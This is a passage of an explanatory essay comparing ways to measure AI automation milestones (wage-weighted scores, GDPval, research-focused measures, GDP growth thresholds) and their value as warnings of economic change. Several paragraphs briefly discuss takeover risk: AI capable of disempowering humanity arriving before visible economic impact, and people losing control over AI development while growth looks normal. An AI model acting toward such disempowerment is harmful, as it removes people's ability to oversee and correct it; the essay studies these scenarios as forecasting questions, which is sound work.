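Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose which fields to test by their share of GDP. Their own test, on which the best model scored 12% when they released it in November 2026, includes chip design, biology and materials science, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. It gives research far more weight than GDPval does, but only because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from fields where top models pay for themselves. For the same reason they include quantitative trading, which may well earn more than it is worth to society.

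### Questions about every task and every job

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about complete automation. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by businesses.

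The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of machines doing every occupation by 2116. The 69-year gap makes little sense, since a machine that can do every task in a job can do the job. Both dates are also outdated after three years of rapid progress. But the gap shows how strongly a milestone's wording can affect its forecast.

Neither question needs any weights, because "every task" includes research no matter what researchers earn. But the date depends entirely on the last task AI becomes able to do. If AI could do all research in 2030 but couldn't run a kindergarten class until 2060, the answer to the survey question would be 2060, even if the economy had changed completely by then.

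### Two systems with the same score

Suppose research earns 3% of all wages. An "office system" can do ordinary work that earns 20% of wages, but no research. A "research system" can do all research, plus ordinary work that earns 17% of wages. Both score 20% on a wage-weighted milestone.

Suppose each system lets people get twice as much done for the same cost in the work it can do. Assume also that wages are 60% of GDP, the capital stock stays the same, and ordinary tasks have an elasticity of substitution of 1. The office system then multiplies output by 2^(0.20 × 0.6), a 9% increase. The research system's ordinary work multiplies it by 2^(0.17 × 0.6), a 7% increase.

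The research system also doubles research, if laboratories' equipment keeps pace. With Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of 0.12, this eventually adds another 9%. If researchers produce all new ideas and Charles Jones's β is 3, it adds 26% instead.

| | Office system | Research system |
|---|---|---|
| Wage-weighted score | 20% | 20% |
| Immediate rise in output | 9% | 7% |
| Eventual rise, research elasticity of 0.12 | 9% | 17% |
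| Eventual rise, if researchers produce all new ideas | 9% | 35% |

The systems also affect growth at different times. If businesses took ten years to adopt the office system, it would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth during that time and nothing afterward. The research system would add slightly less at first, but under the more generous assumption it would overtake the office system in about the second year, or the eighth if discoveries take the average 6.5 years to reach the market. It would still be adding to growth decades later.

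A forecasting model based on the share of tasks AI can do may not distinguish the two systems either. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) estimates growth from the fraction of tasks that AI automates. It includes research on computer chips and AI software, but leaves out productivity growth from all other sources. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model therefore can't show the effects of research in other fields. If a system sped up research in medicine and materials science, *GATE* would not count the resulting productivity growth.

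### A low score before fast growth

AI that could do all research and nothing else would score only 3% on a measure weighted by wages. But if it made research ten times as productive in every field, Charles Jones's model implies that productivity growth would jump from 1% a year to 10% before slowing again.

The score is even less sensitive to AI research. In 2023, Davidson estimated yearly spending at about $20 billion for AI software research and $100 billion for hardware research. People worldwide earned about $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do all of this research would have scored at most 0.24%. Spending has risen since then, but five times as much would raise the maximum score to only 1.2%.

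This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the score as a warning. An AI company could automate nearly all of its own research with hardly any change in the score, then use the faster progress to build systems that can do much of everyone else's work. Davidson expects a milder version of this scenario.

### A high score without fast growth

Machines have already automated most of the work people did in 1700, when most people were farmers. Davidson puts the share at more than 70% in his report, and suggests in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that it may be over 80% for cognitive tasks. Measured by the work of 1700, automation is already very high, but growth has never become explosive.

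Davidson's explanation is that automation happened slowly. Suppose machines take over 90% of tasks, and everyone moves to the remaining 10%. Ten times as many people then do each remaining task, and if machines also produce ten times as much in the other tasks, total output rises tenfold. That is growth of 0.8% a year if it takes 300 years, or 26% a year if it takes ten. A score on a single date is therefore a poor guide to growth, which is why Davidson forecasts how long AI will take to get from 20% to 100%.

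AI can also score high on these measures yet add little to output if it is expensive. Suppose AI can do ordinary work that earns half of all wages, but costs 90% as much as the people it replaces. The saving is 10%, so output rises by only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 3%. Davidson leaves cost out of his measure because he expects computing to be cheap. He estimates that computing power matching a human brain costs about $10 an hour, but accepts that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive. His caution was justified, since Kan and colleagues find that many tasks are already not worth the price of a top model.

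A high score can still be a useful guide to growth. AI that could do everything except research would score 97%, and if Erdil and Barnett are right, investment alone could then make growth many times faster. A score of 20% or 50% is harder to interpret, because people would still have to do much of the ordinary work, and investment would still have diminishing returns.

### What these milestones do well

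People who want to know how much pay is at risk from AI don't need to know which work drives growth. The office system and the research system could each replace work that earns 20% of wages, with similar consequences for household income and payroll taxes. Research rightly has a low weight in a measure of pay at risk because few people do it.

Wage weights also help estimate how much money AI companies could make. On Davidson's figures, each percentage point of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year in wages. When he wrote, AI's annual revenue was between $10 billion and $100 billion, so he concluded that AI probably couldn't yet do even 1% of cognitive tasks.

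There is some evidence that milestones of this kind predict what businesses and workers experience. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga describe a 2026 study by Massenkoff and McCrory, who measured how much people use Claude for the tasks in each occupation. Their measure predicted the US government's projections of which occupations will grow or shrink, while a measure of what AI could do in theory didn't predict them on its own. In computing and mathematical jobs, AI could in theory help with 94% of tasks, but people's use of Claude covered only 33%. Because the government's projections are forecasts, the study doesn't show that either measure predicts actual job losses.

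Newsroom America summarises an OpenAI study from December 2026 that links higher test scores to faster growth in business use. Between April and November, the average business user's weekly requests to OpenAI's top models rose 3.5-fold. OpenAI sells these models, and use could have grown for other reasons, but we would expect this result if the tests measure something useful to employers.

Patwardhan and colleagues designed GDPval to give early notice of AI's economic effects. Adoption and GDP figures show those effects only after businesses have reorganised, which took decades with electricity and computers, whereas a new model's abilities can be tested as soon as it is ready. The authors don't claim that GDPval measures AI's effect on long-run growth, and it would be a mistake to use it that way.

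### Milestones that start from research

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Davidson worked, offered two definitions of transformative AI in 2016. Benjamin Jones quotes both. Under the better-known one, AI is transformative if it brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition needs no weights because it depends only on the result, but nobody can apply it until the transition is under way.

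Karnofsky's other definition is about research. AI qualifies if it can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main cause of such a transition. In 2021 he described a similar but simpler idea, PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), which is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

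PASTA distinguishes the two systems immediately, since the office system can't do any research. It is also easier to recognise in advance than a revolution. But it requires AI to do essentially all of the research. In Benjamin Jones's model, research could become ten times as fast when AI does 60% to 80% of human research tasks, so the economy might change a great deal before PASTA arrives.

A milestone for research alone can fail in the opposite way. The AI that scores 97% by doing everything except research wouldn't count as PASTA, even though it could replace nearly every worker and might greatly speed up growth.

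Davidson keeps two counts, one for all cognitive tasks and one for AI research. His forecast changes considerably depending on which one he uses.

| Time for AI to go from 20% to 100% | Chance, all cognitive tasks | Chance, AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Both columns describe the same expected future, but automation starts earlier in AI research and takes longer. A policymaker who watched AI research would therefore expect more time between the first warning and full automation.

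The computer model in his report shows a smaller difference. In its central scenario, the climb takes 5.0 years for the economy's tasks and 5.5 years for research tasks. Without AI's own help with research, the two periods lengthen to 14 and 12.5 years.

Two counts would also have distinguished the office system, which would score 0% on research, from the research system, which would score 100%. But Davidson's second count covers only AI research, so it would miss AI that transformed medicine or energy. A fuller version would need separate counts for research done on computers and research done in laboratories.

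Some AI benchmarks already treat science as a separate category. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the company ranks AI models, groups tests into knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The company's version of GDPval is an extra test outside the main ranking. A science score shows which models are better at scientific problems, but not what share of a scientist's work they can do.

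### Benjamin Jones's three measurements

Benjamin Jones would replace the single percentage with three measurements for each field of research: the share of tasks AI can do, how much more it achieves per dollar than people do, and how much the remaining tasks limit the field's overall progress.

If a person who costs $100 an hour solves five problems an hour, each problem costs $20. If AI solves the same kind of problem for 50 cents, it is 40 times as cost-effective. Davidson's percentage would count AI as able to do this task whether the ratio was 40 or only slightly above 1.

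Combining results across tasks is harder. Most tests report the average share of correct answers, which lets strong results make up for weak ones. That makes sense for an exam but not for designing a rocket, which one bad part can ruin. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as people at half the tasks and no better at the rest. It is then 50.5 times as productive overall by an ordinary average, but only 1.98 times by a harmonic mean, which Jones thinks is closer to how research works.

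He suggests PaperBench as a model for such measurements. In this test, AI tries to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. The test's designers divided the work into 8,316 parts that a grader can mark separately, and the best AI in the original study succeeded at 21% of them. Researchers could use the results to estimate both the share of tasks and the cost advantage. To measure bottlenecks, they could vary the quality of each part and measure how much the final result changes.

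These measurements would be far more informative about research than a wage share, but they would take far more work. Researchers would have to repeat them in every field, and a laboratory experiment is harder to divide into thousands of parts than a computer program. PaperBench also tests only whether AI can reproduce a discovery, not make one. Jones's measurements would provide no information about jobs, so they could supplement a wage-weighted milestone but not replace it.

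### Waiting for GDP to grow faster

Milestones can also be based on economic growth instead of tasks. Davidson's report uses the time it takes for world GDP growth to rise from 5% a year to 20%. Growth was about 3% when he wrote, and had last exceeded 5% in 2006. He excludes recoveries from wars or disasters, which can cause fast growth without new technology. At 20%, the economy would double in less than four years, and he expects people would struggle to keep up.

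Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a threshold that depends less on arbitrary numbers. He calls AI's takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. For comparison, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

GDP thresholds need no weights because they measure research and ordinary work by what each adds to output. But the effects of research show up in GDP late. Suppose AI took over all research tomorrow and made it ten times as productive. If discoveries took 6.5 years to reach the market, GDP would reflect almost none of the gain until then, and it would never include the value of longer lives.

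Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, makes a related criticism in a post arguing against GDP as a measure of AI timelines. He cares most about when people lose the ability to change how AI development turns out, and he thinks that could happen while growth still looks normal. Davidson agrees that dangerous abilities may come long before any economic sign of them. For example, a new AI system might give one country an overwhelming military advantage without speeding up the development of other technology.

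Davidson roughly estimates a 15% chance that AI capable of disempowering humanity will exist before AI adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy, which corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks. Growth could also speed up too suddenly to serve as a warning. In about a quarter of the simulations that use his central assumption about how hard AGI is to build, a one-year doubling of world output begins before a four-year doubling has finished.

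GDP is therefore better for confirming that AI has transformed the economy than for predicting it.

### Giving research a larger weight

A simple fix would keep the single score but weight research by its value to society. Estimates of that value range from about $4 to $13 of benefit per dollar spent. At $4, research's 3% of wages counts as 12 and the other 97% still counts as 97, so research's weight rises from 3% to 12 ÷ 109, or 11%. At $13, it rises to 39 ÷ 136, or 29%.

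| | Pay alone | $4 per dollar | $13 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research's weight | 3% | 11% | 29% |
| Office system's score | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| Research system's score | 20% | 27% | 41% |
| Score for everything except research | 97% | 89% | 71% |

The new scores put the two systems in the right order, and AI that could do only research would no longer look trivial. But the range is so wide that two forecasters could give the same AI scores of 27% and 41% even if they agreed about what it can do. The $13 is also an average return, and the next dollar spent probably returns less. A fair index would also have to correct the weights of teachers, financial traders and every other occupation, and nobody has made estimates for many of them.

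Even perfect estimates would give the right weights only for small changes. With a fixed weight, the index rises by the same amount, between 2 and 6 percentage points, for each fifth of human research tasks that AI takes over. But in Benjamin Jones's model, if machines are 100 times as productive as today's, taking over the first fifth speeds up progress from 2 times its old rate to 3 times. Taking over the last fifth speeds it up from 27 times to 225 times, because that removes the final bottleneck.

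The value of extra research also depends on how much people already do. If research increases tenfold and β is 3, output eventually rises by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15. An extra researcher then adds only about a fifth as much as before (2.15 ÷ 10). If research grew because spending rose tenfold, not because research became cheaper, a return of $13 on the next dollar would fall to about $2.80, and a return of $4 would fall to about 86 cents. At a return of 86 cents, research would deserve less weight than its pay.
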